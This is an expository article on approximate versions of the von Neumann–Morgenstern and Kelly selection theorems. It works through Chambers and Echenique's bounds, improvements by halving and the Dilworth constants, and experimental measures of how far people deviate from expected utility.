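# Approximate selection theorems: must agents that nearly satisfy the VNM or Kelly conditions resemble utility maximisers or Kelly bettors?

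## The question and the exact theorems it starts from

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the kind of agent that a selection process favours across a broad class of environments. The process might be evolution, machine-learning training or market competition, and an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, firm, animal or program. Much of the material comes from two older results, one from economics and one from gambling. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet four consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. The Kelly criterion gives the share of wealth that a gambler must stake on each bet for the fastest long-run growth. Both results have exact hypotheses, so the VNM theorem does not cover preferences that narrowly fail a condition, and a gambler who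 stakes slightly more than the Kelly share is not a Kelly bettor.

Real agents come close at best. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, asked whether there are approximate versions of the selection theorems. He had not seen anyone discuss them and thought they might be easy to prove. He sketched three:

- For Kelly: an agent whose strategy differs from Kelly betting by at least ε will almost surely lose money relative to a Kelly bettor, at a rate f(ε) that depends on the size of the difference.
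- For VNM: an agent that satisfies a weakened version of the axioms will have high likelihood under Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of noisy choice, or will do well on some other measure of approximate utility maximisation. The closest existing thing he knew of was logical inductors, algorithms for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that no efficient trader can exploit without limit.
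- For the good regulator theorem, the claim that whatever controls a system well must contain a model of it: an approximately optimal regulator is equivalent to something that approximately models the variables in its environment.

Kwa also hoped that the assumptions or the conclusions would describe how humans, companies, animals and ML systems actually work. This is harder than proving the conjectures, because a correct bound can still be useless. A typical person might deviate from the axioms so much that the bound permits almost any behaviour.

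### Selection theorems and coherence theorems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth introduced the term "selection theorem" in *Selection Theorems* (2021). He defines it as a theorem that gives some information about which "type signatures" of agents a process will select for in a broad class of environments. In programming, a function's type signature specifies the kinds of input and output it has. Wentworth extends the term to cover an agent's components, how they connect to each other and to the environment, and how this abstract description relates to the physical system that implements it. A single utility function paired with a probability distribution is one possible type signature, and a committee of several utility functions is another.

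Wentworth counts coherence theorems as selection theorems, although selection does not appear in them. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well however the world turns out, and better in at least one case. A coherence theorem typically shows that every undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Wentworth is explicit that the link to selection is an expectation, not part of the theorem. He expects selection to favour a strategy over one it dominates, all else equal.

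*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), by the LessWrong user adamk, illustrates the gap with an engineer's two prototype floor-cleaning robots. Prototype A rates a room cleanest with polish on the floor, but once the polish is down, it rates the room cleanest without it, so it applies and removes polish forever. Prototype B polishes the floor and moves on to the next room. A's preferences alone show that it wastes polish. But the workshop will end up full of robots like B only if the engineer compares the prototypes and scraps the wasteful one. Markets can similarly remove bad traders by bankrupting them.

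In adamk's version, the further claim assumes that the environment selects agents by their ability to accumulate some measurable, interchangeable resource, and that every action amounts to a bet in that resource. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented under Wentworth's post that coherence arguments are not enough alone, and that one must add something like a monetary resource that the agent does not value for its own sake. Shah thought it likely that ML training selects against wasting resources, which could support the conclusion that trained agents look like expected utility maximisers, provided they have no internal state. Wentworth replied that agents trained on games often do have internal state. He likewise thought that humans lack a utility function because the existing theorems assume too much, not because the argument from evolution is invalid. DragonGod, reviewing the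 post, listed three of the assumptions: that preferences never change, do not depend on the path taken, and rank every pair of options.

In his own review of the post, Kwa concluded that any argument from coherence should ultimately be an argument about selection. An answer to his question therefore has to close two gaps. A real agent may only nearly satisfy the exact condition, and the process that is supposed to enforce the condition may not do so. An approximate version of the VNM theorem closes only the first gap, however good its constants are.

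### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their proof of a theorem about preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over a finite set of prizes, such as trips to Rome, Paris and Oslo. A degenerate lottery gives one prize for certain. Given two lotteries p and q and a number λ between 0 and 1, the mixture λp + (1 − λ)q is the lottery that runs p with probability λ and q otherwise.

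The four axioms, following LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, are these:

1. Completeness. For any lotteries p and q, the agent prefers p, prefers q or is indifferent. Someone who simply cannot compare Paris with a coin toss between Rome and Oslo violates it.
2. Transitivity. If p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. Someone who ranks Rome above Paris and Paris above Oslo must rank Rome above Oslo.
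3. Continuity. If q lies between p and r in the ranking, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. A 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of Oslo might be exactly as good as Paris for certain.
4. Independence. p is at least as good as q if and only if λp + (1 − λ)r is at least as good as λq + (1 − λ)r, for every lottery r and every λ above 0. Someone who prefers Rome to Paris must also prefer "Rome on heads, Oslo on tails" to "Paris on heads, Oslo on tails".

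The theorem: preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function ℓ that gives each prize a number, such that the agent prefers p to q exactly when p has the higher expected value of ℓ. For a lottery with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ over prizes x₁, …, xₙ, this expected value is

ℓ(p) = p₁ℓ(x₁) + … + pₙℓ(xₙ).

From here on, "expected utility function" means a function of this form, which is linear in the probabilities (mathematicians call it affine). The preferences determine ℓ up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. Setting the worst prize to 0 and the best prize to 1 fixes both and gives a normalised utility.

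The proof reduces every lottery to a gamble between the best prize, say Rome, and the worst, say Oslo. Continuity guarantees that each prize is exactly as good as some gamble between the two. The chance of Rome in that gamble is the prize's utility, which is 1 for Rome, 0 for Oslo and, in the example above, 0.7 for Paris. Independence and transitivity imply that replacing each prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble doesn't change how good the lottery is. The result is a single gamble between Rome and Oslo, and its chance of Rome is the original lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that a higher chance of Rome is better, so the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. A lottery with a 50% chance of Paris, 30% of Rome and 20% of Oslo has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.65, so the agent must prefer Paris for certain, at 0.7. Each replacement relies on exact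 indifference, so if an agent's indifferences are slightly off, the error can grow slightly with each prize replaced.

ℓ describes a pattern of choices, which can come from a mechanism with no utilities inside it. The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates anything.

### The Kelly rule

John L. Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, published his rule in 1956. A bettor faces a long series of independent bets and can stake any fraction of current wealth on each. Suppose every bet pays even odds and the bettor wins with probability 0.6. Staking a fraction f multiplies wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Because the effects multiply, their logarithms add, and by the law of large numbers the average increase in log wealth per round converges, with probability 1, to

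G(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is the growth rate. Setting its derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2, and the Kelly bettor stakes 20% of wealth each round. For even odds and a win probability p above one half, the same calculation gives f = 2p − 1. At a 20% stake, the growth rate is about 0.0201, or about 2% a round. A bettor who stakes 20% and wins exactly 60 of 100 rounds ends with about 7.5 times the starting wealth.

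A bettor who maximises expected wealth, by contrast, stakes everything in every round, because each pound staked earns an average profit of 20 pence. After ten rounds the bettor's expected wealth is 6.2 times the starting sum, but the bettor has money left only after winning all ten rounds, which has a probability of 0.6%.

The Kelly bettor is also an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. The VNM theorem does not specify a utility function, and the Kelly criterion uses the logarithm only because the bettor who maximises its expected value will, with probability 1, grow richest in the long run. The Kelly criterion is therefore closer to a claim about selection than any coherence theorem is, at least where wealth decides who survives.

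### Boltzmann choice

An exact maximiser always takes the better option. Under Boltzmann rationality, the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), and the number β measures how reliably it takes the better one. With two options A and B, this comes to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

Suppose an agent chooses between Paris for certain, with utility 0.7, and a coin toss between Rome and Oslo, with expected utility 0.5. At β = 0 it picks at random. At β = 10 it picks Paris 88% of the time, and at β = 50 it picks the coin toss only about once in 22,000 choices. For any fixed β above 0, the agent makes more mistakes when the options are closer in utility, which is roughly how people err too.

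The likelihood of a set of choices is the probability that a model assigns to them. Suppose the agent faces this choice ten times and takes Paris nine times. A model of exact maximisation gives that record probability zero. The Boltzmann model with β = 10 gives it a probability of 0.038, about 39 times its probability under coin-flipping. Kwa's VNM conjecture is that if the axioms nearly hold, some utility function and β give the agent's choices a high likelihood.

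### One broken axiom

*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) starts from a well-known failure of independence, a variant of an example by the economist Maurice Allais. Lottery A gives $4,000 with probability 80%, and lottery B gives $3,000 for certain. Lottery C gives $4,000 with probability 20%, and lottery D gives $3,000 with probability 25%. A, C and D otherwise pay nothing. In experiments, people commonly prefer B to A and C to D.

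No expected utility function is consistent with both preferences. Let $0 have utility 0, $4,000 have utility 1 and $3,000 have utility v. Preferring B to A requires v > 0.8, but preferring C to D requires 0.2 > 0.25v, which means v < 0.8. The preferences violate independence because C is a 25% chance of playing A and D is a 25% chance of playing B.

Someone with this one quirk and otherwise impeccable preferences violates at least one VNM axiom, and so does someone who settles every choice by rolling dice. The theorem therefore implies that no expected utility function represents either person exactly, but it doesn't cover how closely such a function could fit their choices. For most practical purposes we need to know that too, since we would use a utility function to predict the first person's choices but not the second's.

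We also need to know how large the violation is, and in this case it is small. Chambers and Echenique model the choices with cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities before weighing prizes, using parameters that earlier researchers estimated from experiments. If the chance of $3,000 in lottery D rises from 25% to 27%, the model ranks D above C, as independence requires. This adjustment of 0.02 removes the violation for these four lotteries, but Chambers and Echenique note that it does not do so for every lottery the model covers.

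### Four places where "nearly" can enter

"Nearly an expected utility maximiser" can mean at least four things, and an agent can meet one of them while failing another.

The axioms may nearly hold, as in the Allais example, where the deviation is an adjustment of 0.02. One could in principle measure this deviation by asking people which lotteries they find equally good.

An agent's choices may nearly match those of the ideal agent. To check this, one can count how often the agent picks the better option, fit a Boltzmann model to its past choices, or measure how far its stakes are from the Kelly stakes.

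The agent's performance may be nearly the best achievable. The shortfall is called regret when performance means success at a task, and for a bettor it is the loss in growth rate. How well an agent performs can differ greatly from how often it makes the optimal choice. In the 0.6 bet above, a bettor who stakes 21% every round never makes the Kelly choice, yet grows at 0.02008 a round, compared with 0.02014 for the Kelly bettor. A bettor who stakes 20% for 999 rounds and everything on the thousandth agrees with Kelly 99.9% of the time but has a 40% chance of ending with nothing.

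Finally, the representation we attribute to the agent based on its behaviour, such as a utility function or a model of its environment, may be near an ideal one. This is a stronger conclusion than a count of good choices because it can apply to choices the agent has not yet faced.

An approximate selection theorem links two of these with a number. Kwa's VNM conjecture runs from axioms to choices, and his good regulator conjecture runs from performance to representation. The Kelly conjecture runs from performance to choices, though it is easy to read the other way round. It has the form "a bettor whose stakes are at least ε away from Kelly loses at least f(ε)", which is equivalent to "a bettor who loses less than f(ε) has stakes within ε of Kelly". It does not imply that a bettor with stakes near Kelly loses little, which needs its own proof.

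Chambers and Echenique show that if independence holds up to ε, in a sense they make precise, an expected utility function lies near the agent's own utility. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) starts from performance rather than axioms. It shows that an agent with low average regret on a suitable family of prediction tasks must encode, to a stated accuracy, how its actions change its environment. The choice of tasks matters a great deal because, as Nayebi notes, an agent can succeed without an accurate model when its goals extend only one step ahead.

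A number of this kind also needs a scale. An agent that violates only independence still ranks all lotteries consistently, so it still has a utility function u over lotteries, although u is not linear in the probabilities. Cubing u preserves the ranking but changes the distance from u to any ℓ, and Chambers and Echenique point out that without a fixed normalisation one could make that distance as large or as small as one liked. The proof of the exact theorem provides a normalisation. It sets u for each lottery to the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that lottery and a gamble that gives the best prize with probability p and the worst prize otherwise. Distances are then in units of probability. Here ε stands for the measured deviation from an exact condition, and δ for the greatest distance between u and the nearby ℓ. If δ is 0.05, no lottery's value to the agent differs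 from its expected utility by more than a five-point change in the chance of the best prize.

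## Nearly satisfying independence gives a nearby expected utility

The exact VNM proof swaps each prize in a lottery for an equally good gamble between the best prize and the worst, and it needs exact indifference at every swap. Chambers and Echenique let each step be off by up to ε and work out how large the total error can get. They prove two theorems about lotteries that loosen independence in different ways and give very different bounds.

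### Theorem 1: small errors in valuing mixtures

Suppose someone finds a trip to Paris exactly as good as a 70% chance of Rome, with Oslo otherwise. Then a coin toss between Paris and Oslo should be as good as a 35% chance of Rome, because 35% is half of 70%. If the person in fact puts it at 34.5%, the deviation is 0.005. The first theorem's main axiom, ε-reduction of compound lotteries, requires every deviation of this kind to be smaller than ε. (A compound lottery is one whose prizes are themselves lotteries.)

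In symbols, let b be the best prize, w the worst, and ∼ indifference. Suppose that

p₀ ∼ α₀b + (1 − α₀)w,

p₁ ∼ α₁b + (1 − α₁)w,

λp₀ + (1 − λ)p₁ ∼ αb + (1 − α)w.

Then the axiom requires

|α − (λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁)| < ε.

Now let there be d + 1 prizes, and let the agent meet this axiom along with some exact conditions listed further below. Theorem 1 guarantees a utility u that ranks all lotteries as the agent does, and an expected utility function ℓ that agrees with u on every degenerate lottery. Both run from 0 to 1. For a lottery p with n possible prizes, where n is at least 2,

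|u(p) − ℓ(p)| < (n − 1)ε.

No lottery has more than d + 1 prizes, so the gap is below dε everywhere. Once u is fixed, there is only one such ℓ.

With three prizes (Rome, Paris and Oslo) and ε = 0.01, the theorem gives δ = 0.02. The agent's value for any lottery, measured in chances of Rome, is within two percentage points of what an expected utility maximiser would assign. For lotteries over only two of the prizes, it is within one point.

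This determines most of the agent's choices. If two lotteries differ in expected utility by 0.04 or more, the agent must rank them as ℓ does, because it values each one less than 0.02 away from its expected utility. Section 1's lottery of 50% Paris, 30% Rome and 20% Oslo has an expected utility of 0.65. The agent values it between 0.63 and 0.67, so it still prefers Paris for certain, which has a utility of 0.7. But a lottery of 70% Paris, 20% Rome and 10% Oslo has an expected utility of 0.69, and the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent prefers it to Paris. The agent picks an option from any menu whose expected utility is less than 0.04 below that of the best option.

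Suppose a traveller who enjoys a little suspense about Paris values a lottery at its expected utility plus 0.036 × P(1 − P), where P is the chance of Paris. This bonus is zero when Paris is certain or impossible and peaks at 0.009 when P is one half. Mixing two lotteries can change the bonus by at most 0.009, so the traveller satisfies ε-reduction with ε = 0.01. The actual gap between u and ℓ is also 0.009, less than half the theorem's bound.

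### The proof

As in Section 1, u(p) is the chance of the best prize that makes a gamble between the best and worst prizes exactly as good as p. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists, and it is unique because the agent strictly prefers a greater chance of the best prize. Let ℓ be the expected utility function that agrees with u on the prizes.

With u defined this way, the axiom is already a statement about u. For any two lotteries p and q,

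|u(λp + (1 − λ)q) − λu(p) − (1 − λ)u(q)| < ε.

This covers lotteries with two prizes. For longer ones, Chambers and Echenique remove one prize at a time. In the earlier lottery of 50% Paris, 30% Rome and 20% Oslo, removing Rome leaves a lottery q over Paris and Oslo in the proportion 5 to 2, with an expected utility of 5/7 × 0.7 = 0.5. By the axiom, u(q) is within 0.01 of 0.5. The full lottery is a mixture of 30% Rome and 70% q, so by the axiom again its value is within 0.01 of 0.3 + 0.7u(q). The error in u(q) is multiplied by 0.7, so it adds at most 0.007. The full lottery's value is therefore within 0.017 of its expected utility, 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65.

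The general step is the same. If x mixes a prize x₁, at probability λ₁, with a remainder q, then

|u(x) − ℓ(x)| < ε + (1 − λ₁)|u(q) − ℓ(q)|.

Since q has one prize fewer, its own gap is below (n − 2)ε by the previous round of the argument, and the sum is below (n − 1)ε. Inherited errors never grow, because each round multiplies them by a probability. (The order of peeling matters a little. Removing Paris first leaves a gamble between Rome and Oslo, whose value is exact, and the error stays below 0.01.)

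Conversely, if some u that represents the agent lies within ε of an expected utility function with the same normalisation, then the agent satisfies the reduction axiom with 4ε in place of ε. So the axiom isn't much stronger than the conclusion, and an agent that badly fails it can't be close to expected utility on this scale. For the u built in the proof, the factor falls to 2, because the value of the mixture can be off by ε and the weighted average of its parts by another ε. The proofs in the January 2026 version support the constants d and 4; a July 2025 draft gave d − 1 and 3.

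### Why fixing 0 and 1 is not enough

Setting the worst prize to 0 and the best to 1 does not fix a scale, because cubing a utility keeps those two values but changes the distances. Suppose an agent satisfies the VNM axioms exactly, with expected utility ℓ. A coin toss between Rome and Oslo has a value of 0.5 under ℓ and 0.125 under ℓ³. If we took ℓ³ as the agent's u and compared it with the expected utility function that agrees with it on the prizes, we would find a gap of 0.375, even though the agent maximises expected utility perfectly.

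The construction in the proof rules this out because it fixes u on every gamble between best and worst, not only at the two ends. So if u(p) is 0.02 below ℓ(p), the agent would give up p for a chance of Rome two percentage points smaller than an expected utility maximiser would demand.

### Theorem 2: small errors in the mixing weights

Economists more often state the VNM theorem with independence than with reduction of compound lotteries, so Chambers and Echenique also loosen independence directly. Take two equally good lotteries p and q, and mix p with any third lottery r, giving p the weight α. Their ε-independence axiom requires some mixture of q and r to be exactly as good, and the weight α′ on q may differ from α only by less than ε:

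αp + (1 − α)r ∼ α′q + (1 − α′)r.

Under exact independence, α′ would equal α. In the example, Paris is as good as a 70% chance of Rome. If we mix each half and half with Rome, exact independence makes the two mixtures equally good. With ε = 0.01, we may have to change the weight on the 70% chance from 0.5 to, say, 0.493 to make them equally good.

Theorem 2 again delivers a u and an ℓ that agree on the prizes, but the bound is now

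|u(p) − ℓ(p)| < (d + 1)²ε.

For three prizes and ε = 0.01 this is 0.09, against 0.02 from Theorem 1. With ten prizes it is 1, which excludes nothing.

The bound is worse than Theorem 1's because the axiom limits the error in each weight, and these errors add up when the value is calculated. The proof replaces the prizes with their equivalent gambles one at a time. Each replacement can shift every weight in the lottery by up to ε, so after d + 1 replacements each weight may be off by (d + 1)ε. Each of the d + 1 weights multiplies a utility of at most 1, so the total error in value can be up to (d + 1)²ε. In Theorem 1 the axiom limits the error in the value itself, so each step adds at most ε.

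Chambers and Echenique leave open whether Theorem 2 has a converse, but one like that of Theorem 1 fails for the axiom as they word it. When r equals q, the right-hand side is q mixed with itself, which is q whatever α′ is. The axiom therefore requires αp + (1 − α)q to be exactly as good as q, however large or small ε is. This is betweenness, the property that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either.

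The suspense-loving traveller violates betweenness. Paris for certain and a 70% chance of Rome are both worth 0.7, but a coin toss between them has a 50% chance of Paris, so the traveller values it at 0.709. The traveller is within 0.009 of an expected utility function, yet fails ε-independence for every ε. Making the bonus smaller would bring the traveller as close to expected utility as we like, but the traveller would still fail. ε-independence therefore loosens some consequences of independence but keeps betweenness exact, which makes ε-reduction the better definition of "nearly" for most purposes.

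### The Allais choices, measured

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put the four Allais lotteries to respondents, with prizes in Israeli pounds. They found that 80% preferred B (a certain 3,000) to A (an 80% chance of 4,000), and 65% preferred C (a 20% chance of 4,000) to D (a 25% chance of 3,000). (Chambers and Echenique give 82% and 83%, which Kahneman and Tversky found for a different set of lotteries.) If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% chose both B and C, which no expected utility function allows.

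The version of cumulative prospect theory that Chambers and Echenique use has parameters that George Wu and Richard Gonzalez estimated. An amount x with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is worth g(p) × x^0.54, where

g(p) = p^0.74 / (p^0.74 + (1 − p)^0.74)^(1/0.74).

The function g raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, with g(0.2) about 0.25 and g(0.8) about 0.70. If we scale the values so that $4,000 for certain is worth 1, B beats A clearly, by 0.856 to 0.700, but C beats D only by 0.251 to 0.249. Raising the chance of $3,000 in D from 25% to 27% increases D's value to 0.262 and removes the violation. This is the 0.02 adjustment of Section 1, although under the same formula a chance of about 25.3% is enough.

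The ε of Theorem 1 has to cover every deviation for every mixture, whereas the adjustment of 0.02 is just large enough to put C and D back in the right order. So we can't take 0.02 as ε and conclude that δ = 0.04 for three prizes. We can compute some of the other deviations from the formula by converting values into equivalent chances of $4,000.

| Lottery | Equivalent chance of $4,000 in the model | Chance implied by exact reduction |
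|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| 50% chance of $3,000 | 40.3% | 46.8% |
| 25% chance of $3,000 (lottery D) | 19.8% | 23.4% |

The deviation in the second row alone is about 0.066, so ε must be larger than that, and the guarantee for three prizes can't be better than about 0.13. The model's agent is still recognisably close to an expected utility maximiser, but more than three times further away than the four Allais lotteries suggest. Theorem 2 doesn't help either. Under the model's usual rule for three prizes, a coin toss between $3,000 for certain and its equivalent, a 93.7% chance of $4,000, is worth slightly less than either. This violates betweenness, so the model fails ε-independence at every ε.

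Chambers and Echenique also plot the model's value for gambles between the best and worst prizes against a straight line, and the two differ by at most about 0.1. The plot usefully shows how strongly the model distorts probabilities, but it uses the model's own scale. On the scale of Theorem 1, the gap for these gambles is zero by construction, and the distortion appears in the lotteries that include $3,000.

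### What the theorems still assume exactly

Both theorems require preferences to be exactly complete, transitive and continuous. Someone who prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo and Oslo to Rome has no utility function of any kind, so there is no u to compare with ℓ, and δ is undefined. Approximate versions of completeness and transitivity need separate arguments.

Theorem 1 has two further conditions. The first is that some certain prize is at least as good as every lottery, and some certain prize is at least as bad. The second is that a greater chance of the best prize, with the worst as the alternative, is strictly better. Chambers and Echenique consider the second condition uncontroversial, and both are mild for gambles over money. The second is still needed, because without it a lottery could be equivalent to several different chances of the best prize. The proof of Theorem 2 also uses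 it, although the statement of the theorem omits it.

Both theorems also assume, less obviously, that the agent has preferences over final probabilities. Under this assumption, a coin toss for a ticket in a second coin toss is the same gamble as a single 25% chance of winning. Neither theorem applies to an agent that gives different answers to two descriptions of the same probabilities, even if the answers differ only slightly.

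### Estimating the deviation from finite data

Experimenters can test ε-reduction with standard methods. In a multiple price list, a person chooses between a lottery and each of a series of gambles with rising chances of the best prize. The row at which the person switches gives the lottery's equivalent chance. Repeating this for a second lottery and a mixture of the two produces one observed deviation.

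The largest deviation in a set of such answers is a lower bound on ε. Theorem 1 requires an upper bound over all pairs of lotteries and all mixing weights, which no finite list of questions provides without further assumptions. For example, asking only about lottery D in the prospect-theory model would reveal a deviation of 0.036 but miss the deviation of 0.066 at even odds. Answers are also noisy in practice, and the largest of many noisy deviations tends to overstate the true largest deviation.

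Echenique, Imai and Saito (2022), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, start from choices people have already made. In the experiments they analyse, each person divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that a fair random draw would decide which account paid out. The price of one account relative to the other changed from budget to budget. A risk-averse expected utility maximiser, whose utility from x points is v(x), divides the money so that

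(chance of account 1 × v′(x₁)) / (chance of account 2 × v′(x₂)) = price of account 1 / price of account 2.

Here v′ is the value of one more point, which falls as points accumulate. So when the chances are equal, the person never puts more into the more expensive account than into the cheaper one.

To measure departures from this rule, Echenique and colleagues let the person hold a different belief about the draw at each choice, with odds that differ from the true odds by a factor of at most 1 + e. Their measure is the smallest e for which a single risk-averse utility function explains every choice. Suppose account 1 costs 1.5 times as much as account 2, and someone still puts more into account 1. A risk-averse utility function can explain this only if the person thinks account 1 is at least 1.5 times as likely to pay as account 2, which means a belief of at least 60% instead of 50%. So e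 is at least 0.5. Comparisons across several budgets give further constraints of the same kind. Echenique and colleagues prove that the constraints together are necessary and sufficient for such an explanation, and that e is the same if the errors are attributed to misread prices or to random shocks in utility.

They computed e for 3,724 people in three large online experiments in the Netherlands and the United States, where each person faced 25 budgets. Five people were exactly consistent with risk-averse expected utility. The median e was 2.73, 2.53 and 2.08 in the three experiments. So for half the people in each experiment, at least one choice fits risk-averse expected utility only if they assigned one account a 75% or higher chance of being drawn, although the draw was fair. On average, people put more money into the more expensive account in six to nine of the 25 budgets.

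These are large deviations, though the measure exaggerates some of them. A single careless choice can determine a person's e, so Echenique and colleagues recommend recomputing it without one or two observations. The budgets offered also affect e. In one experiment, 172 people had the same value, 3.59, because of a budget on which one account cost 4.6 times as much as the other. The measure also assumes risk aversion, so a consistent expected utility maximiser who liked risk could score badly.

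For 795 of the 3,724 people, some utility function fits all 25 choices perfectly, which is the strongest evidence such data can give that their preferences are complete and transitive. Their values of e were as widely spread as everyone else's. This bears directly on the assumptions of Theorem 1, because it shows that an agent can pass the test for having a utility function and still be far from having an expected utility function.

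But e measures a ratio of odds, while ε measures an error in an equivalent chance, so they are not interchangeable. Echenique and colleagues show the choices of a person who split the money almost equally on every budget, with tiny departures that often favoured the more expensive account. This person's e is 4.39, far above the median. Yet an almost equal split carries almost no risk, and an extremely risk-averse expected utility maximiser would choose nearly the same amounts.

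## How the guarantee weakens with more outcomes and larger stakes

Theorem 1 guarantees that an agent's utility u differs from an expected utility function ℓ by at most (k − 1)ε on lotteries with k possible prizes. With 1,000 prizes and ε = 0.01, the bound is 9.99, which is uninformative because u and ℓ both lie between 0 and 1 and so can never differ by more than 1. Much of this growth comes from the proof, which removes prizes one at a time. Repeatedly splitting the lottery in half instead reduces the bound from 999ε to 10ε, but no proof can stop it from growing with the number of prizes.

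### Splitting a lottery in half

The better bound follows in a few lines from the inequality behind Theorem 1, though Chambers and Echenique's paper does not include the bound. Under that inequality, the value of a mixture is within ε of the weighted average of the values of its two parts.

A lottery with four equally likely prizes, Rome, Paris, Madrid and Oslo, is an even mixture of a Rome-or-Paris lottery and a Madrid-or-Oslo lottery. Each half has two prizes, so its value is within ε of its expected utility. The average of the two values is therefore within ε of the full lottery's expected utility. The full lottery's value is within ε of that average, so the total error is below 2ε, whereas Theorem 1 allows 3ε.

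In general, if x is a mixture of y, at probability λ, and z,

|u(x) − ℓ(x)| < ε + λ|u(y) − ℓ(y)| + (1 − λ)|u(z) − ℓ(z)|.

The errors in y and z average instead of adding up, so a round of halving costs one ε however many pieces there are. Halving stops at single prizes, where u and ℓ agree. Starting from k prizes, this takes log₂ k rounds, rounded up, so for two or more prizes

|u(x) − ℓ(x)| < ⌈log₂ k⌉ε.

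For 1,000 prizes, the largest piece shrinks to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, which makes ten rounds.

The bound is often tighter still for uneven lotteries. Each split is like a yes-or-no question about which prize came up, and the gap is less than ε times the average number of questions needed to identify the prize. Suppose one prize has a probability of 90% and 999 others share the remaining 10%. We ask about the likely prize first and need up to ten more questions only if the answer is no. The average is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, so the gap is below 2ε. Having many prizes loosens the bound much only when the lottery spreads its probability widely among them.

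### The best possible constants

Mathematicians had already solved almost the same problem. A function is convex if its value at a mixture never exceeds the weighted average of its values at the parts. In 1952, Donald Hyers and Stanisław Ulam considered functions that may exceed this average by up to ε. They proved that every such function lies within ε times a constant of some convex function. The constant depends only on the number of dimensions n, which is k − 1 for lotteries over k prizes. *Approximately Convex Functions* (Páles, 2008) gives the history of this constant. Hyers and Ulam's own bound was about n/4, and later work by Green and Cholewa reduced it to about ½ log₂ n. Laczkovich then showed that the constant is at least ¼ log₂(n/2), so it grows logarithmically with n.

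Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (2002) found the exact values. They asked how high a function can rise if it satisfies the Hyers–Ulam condition with ε = 1 and is zero on every degenerate lottery. For k prizes, the answer is

⌊log₂(k − 1)⌋ + 2(k − 2^⌊log₂(k − 1)⌋)/k,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. We can apply this to u − ℓ, which is zero on every degenerate lottery. Both u − ℓ and its negative satisfy the condition with the agent's ε, so the gap is at most ε times this number in either direction.

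| Number of prizes | Theorem 1 | Halving | Dilworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2ε | 2ε | 1.67ε |
| 10 | 9ε | 4ε | 3.40ε |
| 1,000 | 999ε | 10ε | 9.98ε |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999ε | 20ε | 19.95ε |

Halving gives a constant close to the exact one. If ε is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.2 even with a million prizes, so the guarantee is loose but still informative.

*Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and Estimating the Size of Convex Hulls* (Dilworth, Howard and Roberts, 1998) gives the constant for functions that satisfy the condition only for even mixtures. For 1,000 prizes, it is 11.95. An experimenter could therefore test ε using just coin tosses between lotteries, which would weaken the guarantee by only about 2ε.

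### A traveller who likes variety

The logarithm is not an artefact of the proofs, as an example shows. A traveller ranks Rome best and Oslo worst, with n middling towns in between. Each middling town is exactly as good as a coin toss between Rome and Oslo, so its utility is 1/2. But the traveller also likes not knowing which middling town they will visit.

We can measure this uncertainty with entropy, in bits. A lottery's entropy is 0 if one prize is certain, 1 if two prizes are equally likely, and log₂ n if n prizes are equally likely. Let m be the chance that a lottery gives a middling town, and let H be the entropy of the lottery conditional on its giving one. The traveller's utility is

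u(p) = ℓ(p) + κmH,

where ℓ(p) is the chance of Rome plus m/2, and κ is the strength of the taste for variety. We need κ log₂ n to be at most 1/2, so that no lottery is better than Rome.

Suppose there are 1,024 middling towns and κ = 0.05. One town for certain is worth 0.5, an even draw between two towns is worth 0.55, and an even draw from four is worth 0.6. Each doubling of the number of towns adds 0.05, so after ten doublings an even draw from all 1,024 is worth 1, as much as Rome.

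This traveller nevertheless comes close to satisfying the reduction axiom. When we mix two lotteries, ℓ contributes no error because it is linear. Mixing adds at most one bit of uncertainty, about which lottery the town came from. So mH exceeds the weighted average of its values for the two lotteries by at most 1, and never falls below that average. The deviation is therefore at most κ. The traveller meets the other conditions of Theorem 1 exactly: the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, Rome and Oslo are the best and worst prizes, and a greater chance of Rome instead of Oslo is always better. In a gamble between Rome and Oslo, u equals the chance of Rome, so it is on the right scale.

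For the even draw over all the middling towns, the gap u − ℓ is κ log₂ n. In the example this is 10κ = 0.5, the largest gap the halving bound allows for a lottery with 1,024 prizes. The same assumptions therefore cannot give a smaller bound for lotteries of that size.

If the number of towns grows and κ falls so that κ log₂ n stays at 1/2, the deviation from the axiom shrinks towards zero, but the gap stays at 1/2.

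ℓ has to agree with u on degenerate lotteries, so an expected utility function without that constraint might fit better. Suppose that L is an expected utility function within η of u everywhere. It assigns each middling town at most 1/2 + η, so it assigns the even draw at most 1/2 + η too. But the traveller values that draw at 1, so L must assign it at least 1 − η. Both bounds can hold only if η is at least 1/4. Assigning every middling town a utility of 3/4 achieves η = 1/4.

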